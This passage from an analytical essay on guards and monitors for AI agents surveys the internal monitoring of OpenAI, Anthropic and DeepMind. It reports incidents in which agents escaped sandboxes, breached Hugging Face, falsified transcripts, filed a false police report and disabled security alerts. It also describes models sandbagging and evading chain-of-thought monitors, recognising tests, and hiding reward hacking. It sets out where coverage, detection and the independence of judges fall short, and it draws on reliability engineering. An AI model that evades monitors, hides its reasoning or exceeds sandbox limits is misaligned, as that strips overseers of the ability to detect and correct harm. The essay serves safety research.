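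All these error rates were measured on fixed sets of texts or actions, but a guard that blocks an agent changes what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a guard, and on which the judge has identical error rates. After a block, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Records made without the guard therefore can't show which system will need more intervention.

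In principle, the guard should take these after-effects into account. In Ray's model, it should block an action when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ.

Here p is the probability that the action is a violation, λ is the cost of a violation, and w is the cost of blocking an acceptable action. Γ is the extra future cost expected from blocking the action instead of allowing it. Suppose p is 10%, λ is 100 and w is 5. The left side is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, so the guard should block if blocking has no later effects (Γ = 0), but not if it would trigger retries with an expected cost of 8 (Γ = 8). In a small artificial model Ray worked through, where a blocked agent can retry, a guard that used the whole history incurred about half the cost of one with a fixed threshold.

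The hard part is finding out what Γ is for a real agent, which requires running the agent with the guard in place. Ray did so for 949 runs with each of two judges and another 949 without a guard. In these runs, an attacker tried to get the agent to carry out a task that its user hadn't requested:

| Guard | Calls blocked | Runs in which the attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
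| None | None | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most of the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger one interfered much less, but its effect on attacks was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Ray then ran 389 tasks with and without each guard. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guard, and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a guard as proof that blocking changed the agent's behaviour, although some may reflect ordinary variation between runs.

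Lin and colleagues also tested their guard both on benchmark runs and live. On benchmark runs where the danger built up over many steps, it stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96% of unsafe cases. When it intervened live while an agent worked, its safety rate was 73%. Because the two measures differ, they don't show how much of the gap comes from the agent's reactions, but a buyer who had read only the first figure would have expected too much of the guard.

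## What have AI developers' monitors caught and missed?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use learned guards to watch the AI agents that work inside their own companies. Because these agents do real work, the guards' record could be more informative than a benchmark. Most of the guards are monitors in the strict sense, since they report to people and don't block anything themselves. Nearly everything the public knows about them comes from the companies that run them.

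### OpenAI's monitoring system

In March 2026, OpenAI described a single monitor for its internal coding agents. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that it ran on the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning setting. By 29 October, when OpenAI published a fuller account, the company had a system of several layers. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article about that account, describes them as follows:

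1. Probes score the guarded model's activations. They pass on anything that looks suspicious, together with a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.
2. A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, its use of tools and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. The reviewer gets the same context that the agent had when it acted.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the guarded agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need a response, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
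4. In sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The last step goes some way towards the closer watch on network traffic that Simon Willison asked for.

OpenAI sends on the random 5% because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A problem the probes miss still has a one in 20 chance of reaching the reviewer. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI skips the probes and sends traffic straight to the reviewer for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models and for employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. In both cases, the reviewer runs at the end of each of the agent's turns and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

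The system covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. It also covers most work by somewhat weaker models. But not every alert can wake someone up:

| Source of the alert | When the system can page a person |
|---|---|
| Training of the most advanced models | At any hour |
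| Employees' use of Codex | Never, because paging is off |
| Other monitored traffic | During working hours |

Diario TI reports that false alarms are the reason for these restrictions. The most urgent alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, but an alert from outside the training of advanced models that arrives at 7 p.m. on a Friday might wait 62 hours, until someone starts work at 9 a.m. on Monday. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would make the monitor an enforcer that, like a watchdog, acts when an expected response doesn't arrive.

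OpenAI also runs a version of the system on outside customers' use of Astra with tools. It can pause a conversation and send alerts to business customers, but it doesn't routinely refer cases to OpenAI's staff. It may also have less context when OpenAI has promised a customer not to keep any data.

### The Hugging Face breach and the September escape

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, the company had monitors for misaligned behaviour but hadn't switched them on for its internal cybersecurity evaluations. The agents escaped an environment meant to cut them off from the internet, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

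In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) responds to a physicist who cited the breach as proof that containment and monitoring have failed. Henry argues that the breach couldn't show monitoring to be inadequate, because the monitoring wasn't running. He is right that we can't judge the monitors' accuracy from the breach. But Anderson's first requirement for a guard was that it must always be invoked, and OpenAI's monitoring failed that requirement, however accurate the monitors were.

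OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour to its new monitoring system to find out what would have happened had it been in place. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the point at which they had breached Hugging Face. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company believes this would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents "well before our models were able to access external services".

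That is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the replay. OpenAI also knew about the incident when it expanded the system, which makes the test easier than a new attack would be. The replay also measures only when the alert would have gone out, not when somebody would have dealt with it. The July agents were in an evaluation, and the current rules seem to stop paging for evaluations outside working hours. A warning sent late on a Friday could have gone unread for the full 30 hours.

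An escape in September provides better evidence, because the monitors were running at the time. A model in training used a mistake in the network's configuration to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune, and resumed on 1 October.

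These times also come from OpenAI. If they are correct, the monitor worked well, although 18 minutes is a long time for a program with internet access. A monitor of this kind can shorten an escape but can't prevent one. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI therefore combines monitoring with stronger isolation. The company argues for training frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out.

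### Anthropic's searches after the event

Anthropic's monitoring has relied more on reviewing records afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats this asynchronous monitoring separately from measures that block actions, such as isolated environments and reviews of code changes. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that, as of 15 July, automated monitors checked transcripts of Claude's use inside the company after the work was done. The monitors were weaker models than those they checked, which presumably made them cheaper to run but more likely to misinterpret a stronger model's actions. Anthropic said the monitors covered most high-risk internal use but did not give a percentage.

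For some traffic, the monitors read only one transcript in 500 (0.2%). A sample like this can measure common behaviour fairly well. If 1% of a million transcripts contained a minor form of cheating, about 20 of the 2,000 sampled transcripts would contain it. But the sample is a poor way to catch rare events. Even an incident that left traces in 100 transcripts would have only an 18% chance of appearing in the sample, and the monitor would still have to recognise it.

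This sampled traffic included several serious incidents. During cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic had used an AI agent to select the transcripts, and the agent missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while preparing records for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

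Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, or just under 2%, that contained signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that missed nearly half of all such incidents would still have about a one in ten chance of finding all four.

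Some problems took a long time to surface. In October, Anthropic disclosed several kinds of unintended action by its models, including submitting forms on real websites. In one case, a model made a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Diario TI, which cites The Hacker News. Reading transcripts afterwards can help a company prevent similar reports, but it happens too late to protect the police who received this one.

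Anthropic has since added a faster guard to its evaluations. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a classifier now checks in real time for attempts to leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and notifies a person. This guard is an enforcer, and an automatic response is easier to justify because its job is much narrower than that of the monitors that read transcripts.

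### How Google DeepMind proposes to measure monitoring

Google DeepMind published a plan in June that treats AI agents somewhat like employees who might be disloyal. Its three proposed measures of monitoring are how much of the agents' activity it covers, how well it detects problems there, and how quickly somebody responds.

The measures are useful because weaknesses in them multiply. Suppose a monitor covers 90% of activity, detects 80% of the problems in what it covers, and gets someone to respond in time to half of those. It then helps with only 36% of all problems, even though each figure might sound acceptable by itself. (The figures are invented.)

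DeepMind has released less about results. Diario TI reports that a prototype reviewed about a million completed coding-agent tasks and became the basis for a live monitor on an agent called Gemini Spark. Most of what the prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or over-eagerness, with no sign of hostile intent. These alerts weren't necessarily false alarms, because an over-eager agent can still delete the wrong files.

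METR has done external reviews of monitoring at OpenAI, with the AI safety group Redwood Research, and at Anthropic. The reviews found incomplete coverage at both companies and slow human review at Anthropic. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults found in its monitoring. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of its report. OpenAI could remove anything it considered confidential from its review, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the other, though it asked for no redactions.

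Most of the known failures involve coverage or speed. OpenAI's monitors were off in July, and Anthropic's first search left out a set of transcripts. This doesn't show that detection is the strong point of these systems. A company that discovers it never checked some records can go back and check them, but it may have no reason to look again at a record that a monitor read and wrongly approved.

### Can a monitor trust what an agent writes?

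All three companies rely heavily on reading their models' chains of thought, because an action often looks the same whether the reason for it is good or bad. An agent that edits a test file, for example, may be correcting an error in the test or making sure that its own faulty code passes. The chain of thought can show which, sometimes very explicitly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models planning to cheat on a task would write things like "Let's hack", and that a second language model could detect this.

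In the same research, OpenAI tried penalising models in training whenever their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Most of the cheating continued, but the models learned to stop writing about it, which left the monitor with less evidence.

OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when its monitors flag something during training, and it keeps the flagged example in the training data. Anthropic likewise says it doesn't train its models against the monitor that looks for cheating in training. The drawback is that a company may see a model being rewarded for bad behaviour and not correct it directly, though it can still fix the task that rewarded cheating or stop the run.

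Even without such penalties, reasoning may become less revealing as models improve. OpenAI defines "monitorability" as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks.

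These findings come mainly from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they show the model's abilities rather than its usual behavior. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. It infers from this that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because a model that has to work through a difficult plan in writing will struggle to keep the plan out of the text.

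The fall in monitorability makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. OpenAI counts this as a sign of better behaviour, and its separate tests of whether Astra respects security boundaries also suggest this. But fewer flags could also mean that the monitor missed more. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90 of those, 45 flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved 50 times with the same detection rate, or 100 times with half the detection rate.

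A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. In an incident involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it saw the chain of thought and about 50% when it didn't, according to Diario TI's account of METR's work. This is probably because the model's reasoning justified the actions and the monitor accepted the justification.

Anthropic's account of its evaluation incidents suggests how this might happen. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. ITmedia reports that Anthropic identified "motivated reasoning" as one possible cause, meaning that the models explained away evidence against their existing assumptions. A monitor that reads many pages about a simulated company may well conclude that no real people are at risk, while one that sees only the commands doesn't have that description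 to draw on.

These figures come from one incident and don't include a false-alarm rate, so they don't show that monitors should ignore reasoning. Without the reasoning, the monitor may have flagged more of everything, including harmless actions. Developers could reasonably run the monitor both with and without the chain of thought and investigate if either version flags an action. This would take more computing and produce more false alarms, but a persuasive explanation would be less likely to get a dangerous action past the monitor.

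Other evidence can partly compensate when a model's written reasoning is unreliable. OpenAI's network logs and activation probes don't depend on what the model writes. Both are less informative about motives, though, and the methods for interpreting activations are still immature. Henry quotes Google DeepMind researchers who wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques work poorly with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. He found no mention of activations in OpenAI's or METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved and worked mostly from transcripts and the agents' messages, even though the agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

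### Why nobody knows the miss rate

To calculate a monitor's miss rate, a company needs to know how many violations took place, including the ones the monitor missed. In real traffic, it usually knows only about detected violations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, says that monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that results from OpenAI's own researchers may not apply to other users.

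The random sample behind OpenAI's probes can help estimate how many problems the probes miss. Suppose the probes clear a million exchanges and the reviewer finds three problems in the 50,000 it samples. Multiplying by 20 suggests that the probes missed about 60 problems, though with only three cases the true number could easily be anywhere from about 12 to 175. This is a good way to measure the probes but not the whole system, because it counts only problems that the reviewer recognises, and a sufficiently convincing explanation might get past the reviewer too.

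Reports from people provide another check. In March, OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported independently. If there had been 20 such reports, this would suggest that the monitor missed no more than about 14% of problems of that kind. But this check leaves out the problems employees don't notice, which are the ones that matter most for a monitor.

A company can also test monitors on cases where it knows the answer. OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. It says that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more than those based on two smaller models, but that it had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's October account gives no detection rates. Publishing them would help outsiders compare successive versions of the system, even if the rates in real traffic differed considerably.

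Models may behave differently in tests than in real work, because they can sometimes tell the two apart. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, and may also understand more about how the company monitors them. Models that recognise a test could behave better in it than they would in real use. In one OpenAI study, however, models that thought a lot about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. It is therefore hard to predict whether tests will make a model look better or worse than it is, and a company can't correct for the error by assuming that real behaviour is always worse.

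OpenAI tries to narrow the gap by replaying real conversations with the identifying details removed and asking different models to continue them. A separate language model simulates the tools. The tasks are realistic, but the simulated tools can give inconsistent answers, which a capable model may detect. The company also uses AI agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, then checks whether its safeguards would catch the misbehavior. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. They are good for finding a monitor's weak points but can't measure how often those situations arise in ordinary work.

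Successful blocking can also leave a company knowing less about how the model behaves. If a guard stops an agent's first step towards an unauthorised server, nobody learns whether the agent would have turned back by itself or gone on to do something worse.

Public records are more selective still. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set up a voluntary process for disclosing unexpected behaviour, beginning with six reports from the previous six months. In one disclosed case, an agent disabled security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages applied to them too. Such cases help other developers recognise mistakes they might not have thought of, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because a company can disclose only the incidents it has noticed and, under a voluntary process, chooses which of those to publish.

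## How independent is an independent guard?

If a company knew its monitor's miss rate, it could multiply that by the rate at which its agents misbehave to find out how much misbehaviour gets through, but only if the guard and the guarded system failed independently.

Suppose a control system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act correctly. Its guard examines the same demands and would misjudge 1 in 100 of them. The chance that both fail is

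P(both fail) = P(system fails) × P(guard fails, given that the system fails).

Suppose a system fails on 1,000 of a million demands and its guard fails on 10,000, or 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, the guard fails on 10 of the 1,000 demands where the system fails, so both fail on 1 demand in 100,000. If the same conditions tend to make both fail, the guard might fail on 500 of those 1,000 demands. Both then fail on 1 demand in 2,000, which is 50 times as often. The guard's overall failure rate can be 1 in 100 in either case, because the 500 shared failures are only a twentieth of its 10,000.

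To distinguish these cases, a tester has to check the guard on demands where the system failed, not on ordinary ones. To show with 95% confidence that the guard misses fewer than 1% of these failures, the tester needs to see it catch about 300 in a row, which takes about 300,000 demands. For the most critical aircraft systems, regulators expect no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

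### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Some engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams work from the same specification, and the system runs all their programs and uses the majority answer. With only two programs, the system can treat a disagreement as a warning. Swedish State Railways did this around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if the two programs gave different results.

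Knight and Leveson tested this hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

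Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so the teaching at one of them can't explain the result.

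Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students called this an unfair test of the method. They considered the task too small, the testing inadequate and the programming casual, and said that a stricter experiment of their own had produced very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that they had found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A low count of identical faults doesn't show that programs fail independently, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input.

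This account comes from one side of the dispute, but a later study supports it. For *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a team led by David Eckhardt of NASA tested 20 programs from four universities. Knight and Leveson say the team, which included one of their critics, also found that the failures weren't independent.

Extra programs can reduce failures even when they don't fail independently. Knight and Leveson reported that groups of three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for a single program. The groups' failure rate was about 17 times lower, but the programs' individual failure rates imply that it would have been over 600 times lower if they had failed independently.

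### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Knight and Leveson's programmers gave similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest, and they made some of the same mistakes in those parts. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson investigated this pattern in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990).

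Hard inputs can produce the fifty-fold difference in the opening example even if the system and the guard share no code. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard. The system fails on 10% of the hard inputs and none of the others, so it fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs. The guard fails on half of the hard inputs and about 0.5% of the others, so it fails on about 1 in 100. Even if their failures on hard inputs are independent, both fail on 5% of the hard inputs, which is 1 in 2,000 of all inputs.

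Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here p_A and p_B are the two overall failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are each program's probability of failing on a particular demand. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both programs. If the guard did best where the system did worst, the covariance would be negative and the two would fail together less often than independence predicts. The purpose of having a different team write the guard is therefore to get a guard that tends to fail on different demands from the system.

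### A guard simple enough to be perfect

The covariance is usually unknown and hard to estimate, so Littlewood and Rushby looked for a case that doesn't require it. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might be able to claim that it has none.

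Littlewood and Rushby call a guard perfect if it will never fail in the critical way, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of this, so they give the guard a probability q of being imperfect. If p is the main system's failure rate per demand, their argument runs as follows:

1. The pair can fail only if the main system fails and the guard is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect guard fails every time the main system does.
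3. Whether the guard is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next, so for given values of p and q, a failure of the main system doesn't make an imperfect guard any more likely.
4. The chance that both fail is therefore at most p × q.

If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, the limit is 1 in 100,000. These are the same numbers as in the opening example, but the 1 in 100 is now the chance that the guard has any relevant fault. This limit averages two possibilities: a 99% chance that the pair never fails, and a 1% chance that the guard is worthless and the pair fails once in 1,000 demands.

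The two parts may still share a cause of failure, such as a misunderstanding of what the plant needs. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term C, which makes the limit C + p × q. They suggest setting C at 1 in 100,000, the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause faults. The total is then about 1 in 50,000. If engineers improved both p and q to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000, and only work on the shared causes could reduce it much further.

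The figure for q needs a different kind of evidence from the figure for p. Realistic random testing can show that the main system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. To support the claim that the guard is probably perfect, its builders need:

- a precise statement of what must never happen, and good reason to believe that it captures the real danger;
- a proof, preferably one that a machine has checked, that the guard meets the statement;
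- tests without a single failure.

If the final checks find even one fault, the claim no longer holds and the builders have to replace the guard. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. They acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities, so the figure of 1 in 100 is an expert judgement rather than a measurement.

This argument might apply to a small program that enforces the email assistant's daily payment cap, but not to a learned guard, because its developers already know that it sometimes misses violations. A learned guard's q is 1, so the limit is the main system's own failure rate. The guard may still prevent many failures, but its developers have to measure how many.

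### The risk of needless intervention

A guard may also intervene when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby calculate this risk separately, multiplying the chance that the guard has a flaw that causes needless interventions by how often a guard with that flaw would make them. If the chance is 1 in 100 and a flawed guard would intervene needlessly once every 1,000 hours, the result is, on average, one needless intervention every 100,000 hours.

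A guard's needless interventions may be rare but still far outnumber the disasters it prevents. In an invented example, emergencies arise once every 10,000 hours and the main system mishandles 1 in 1,000 of them, so an unguarded system has a disaster once every 10 million hours. A guard that intervened needlessly once every 100,000 hours would do so about 100 times for every disaster it prevented. This would be a good trade-off if the intervention only delayed a payment, but a poor one if it shut down an aircraft's controls.

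Littlewood and Rushby describe what happened on American Airlines flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and responded by resetting part of the electronics. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, because it had stalled. The reset blanked the main displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor had met its specification, so even a perfect guard in Littlewood and Rushby's sense would have done the same.

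### The safety bag

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes a guard called a safety bag. This external monitor runs on its own computer, and engineers build it to a different specification from the main system's. It checks whether the main computer's actions are safe, but not whether they are correct. It can also prevent the system from entering an unsafe state.

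Railway signalling suits this design because a stopped train is usually safe. In Elektra, a signalling system that Austrian railways adopted in the late 1980s, one channel determines which points to move and which signals to clear. The other, a safety bag, checks those commands against a separately written set of safety rules. If the main channel issued a command to clear a signal for an occupied section of track, the safety bag would block it. It would allow a command that sent a train to the wrong platform by a safe route.

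The different specification matters because programs that follow the same specification will agree even when it is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A340 that lost power from two engines in 2005 while flying from Hong Kong to London, although it had plenty of fuel in its other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever it rated as healthier. The one it chose had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms.

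Littlewood and Rushby trace these failures to a mistaken idea of what made a computer healthy, which was in the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer. The two would instead have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. Such a monitor is based on what the aircraft needs to fly safely rather than on what its computers are supposed to do, and it could have raised the alarm much earlier.

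### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Language models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again. Developers also use one model, or several together, to judge another. They usually hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

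*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

In the larger set, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models that shared a basic design agreed about 8 points more often. But models with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A more accurate guard may therefore make fewer errors, but those errors may be more like the ones made by the model it guards.

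Kim and colleagues also had models mark other models' answers. A judge that made the same mistake as the model it was marking accepted the wrong answer, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself.

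Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Together the models were right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

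Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of effective votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would count as only about 2.6 votes.

Some of these sentence pairs were ambiguous, and all nine models may have settled on a reasonable minority reading. But ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation, because Kohli's figures for human annotators were higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three sets of questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence in another panel, where ten judges were worth 3.5 effective votes. Using different models reduced the correlation between judges' errors but didn't eliminate it. The correlation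 averaged 0.24 across different models, against 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training.

None of these studies measured how often a guard misses a particular agent's harmful actions. Their results still make independence a poor default assumption, including for the staged screening that many developers use.

A model used to guard itself may be too lenient. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten models studied often judged an action more leniently when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work. In one coding test, a model that rated its code in a fresh conversation separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When it wrote and rated the code in the same reply, the AUC fell to 0.89. In another test, the bias made models five times as likely to approve code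 that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and the bias was much weaker for actions by other models or by people. A developer can avoid much of the bias by having the guard judge each action in a new conversation, but the two copies would still share blind spots. Developers also need to test a self-monitoring model on actions it has just taken, because tests on other models' actions can make it look more reliable than it is.

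### What keeps a guard separate?

A guard can differ from the guarded system in several ways, each of which deals with a different shared cause of failure:

| What differs | Shared failure it can prevent | What the two may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Both follow the same mistaken requirement | A wrong idea of what is dangerous |
| Training data | Both learn the same error | Much of the same public text |
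| Maker | Both inherit the same code or habits | The same hard inputs |
| Inputs | One false reading or misleading text fools both | The same blind spots |
| Hardware | One crash or intrusion disables both | A network or power supply |
| Owner | One manager switches off or weakens both | The same supplier |

It is easy to check whether a guard and the software it monitors come from different makers, but the studies of language models suggest that this alone adds only a little independence. Different training data might help more, though outsiders often can't find out what data a model was trained on.

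Giving the guard different inputs usually helps more. The spare flight computer on Qantas flight 72 repeated the first one's error because both used the same data and filter. A guard on the email assistant could check payments against the bank's records instead of the assistant's own summary. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to panels of models that check factual claims. When a panel's approval looks risky because its members may share an error, the system checks the claim against evidence instead of collecting more verdicts. However, a guard that uses none of the main system's information may raise more false alarms.

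Running a guard on separate hardware protects it from tampering as well as crashes. OpenAI's agents might have been able to reach a monitor running on the research cluster they broke into. Separate hardware protects a guard much less if the same password controls both machines.

Separate ownership of a guard protects against decisions to run without it more than against faults. Uber switched off its test cars' factory braking system, and OpenAI's monitors were off during the Hugging Face breach. In both cases, one company controlled both the guard and the guarded system, and wanted the work to go ahead. American market rules limit this problem by generally putting the broker in charge of the checks, rather than the customer whose program is trading.

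An outside owner has drawbacks too. AI developers may be unwilling to let another company see their models' activations or chains of thought, which could leave the guard with less evidence. If the developer pays for the guard and can cancel the contract, the supplier also has a reason to raise few objections. Separate ownership doesn't make the guard's errors more independent of the agent's. If a bank's payment agent and an outside firm's guard both run on the same language model, an invoice that fools the agent may well fool the guard.

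## Who guards the guards?

If every automated system needs a guard, then an automated guard needs its own guard, and so on without end. The Etzionis raised this problem themselves in 2016, in *To Keep AI Safe — Use AI*. They admitted that nobody seemed to have a satisfactory answer, but offered two partial ones. Several guardians should share power so that they can check one another, and people should have the final say. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* adds that guardians, like the programs they oversee, should have an off switch.

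Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture in economics, examined the same problem in human institutions. He began with a speaker in Plato's *Republic*, who calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard, and the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought a husband couldn't trust the guards he set over his wife. If Juvenal is right, each guard needs another, and even guards who can watch several others eventually run out of time. But Hurwicz observed that people enforce many rules fairly well, so real chains of guards must end somewhere. Some end with what he called intervenors, people who believe in the rules and have the power to discipline others. Others end with voters, a physical device or guards who watch one another in a circle.

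Unlike a human guard, a simple program that enforces a payment cap can't take a bribe, but it may contain a fault. Incentives such as the threat of dismissal work only on the people and companies that build and run it.

### A guard that people can prove correct

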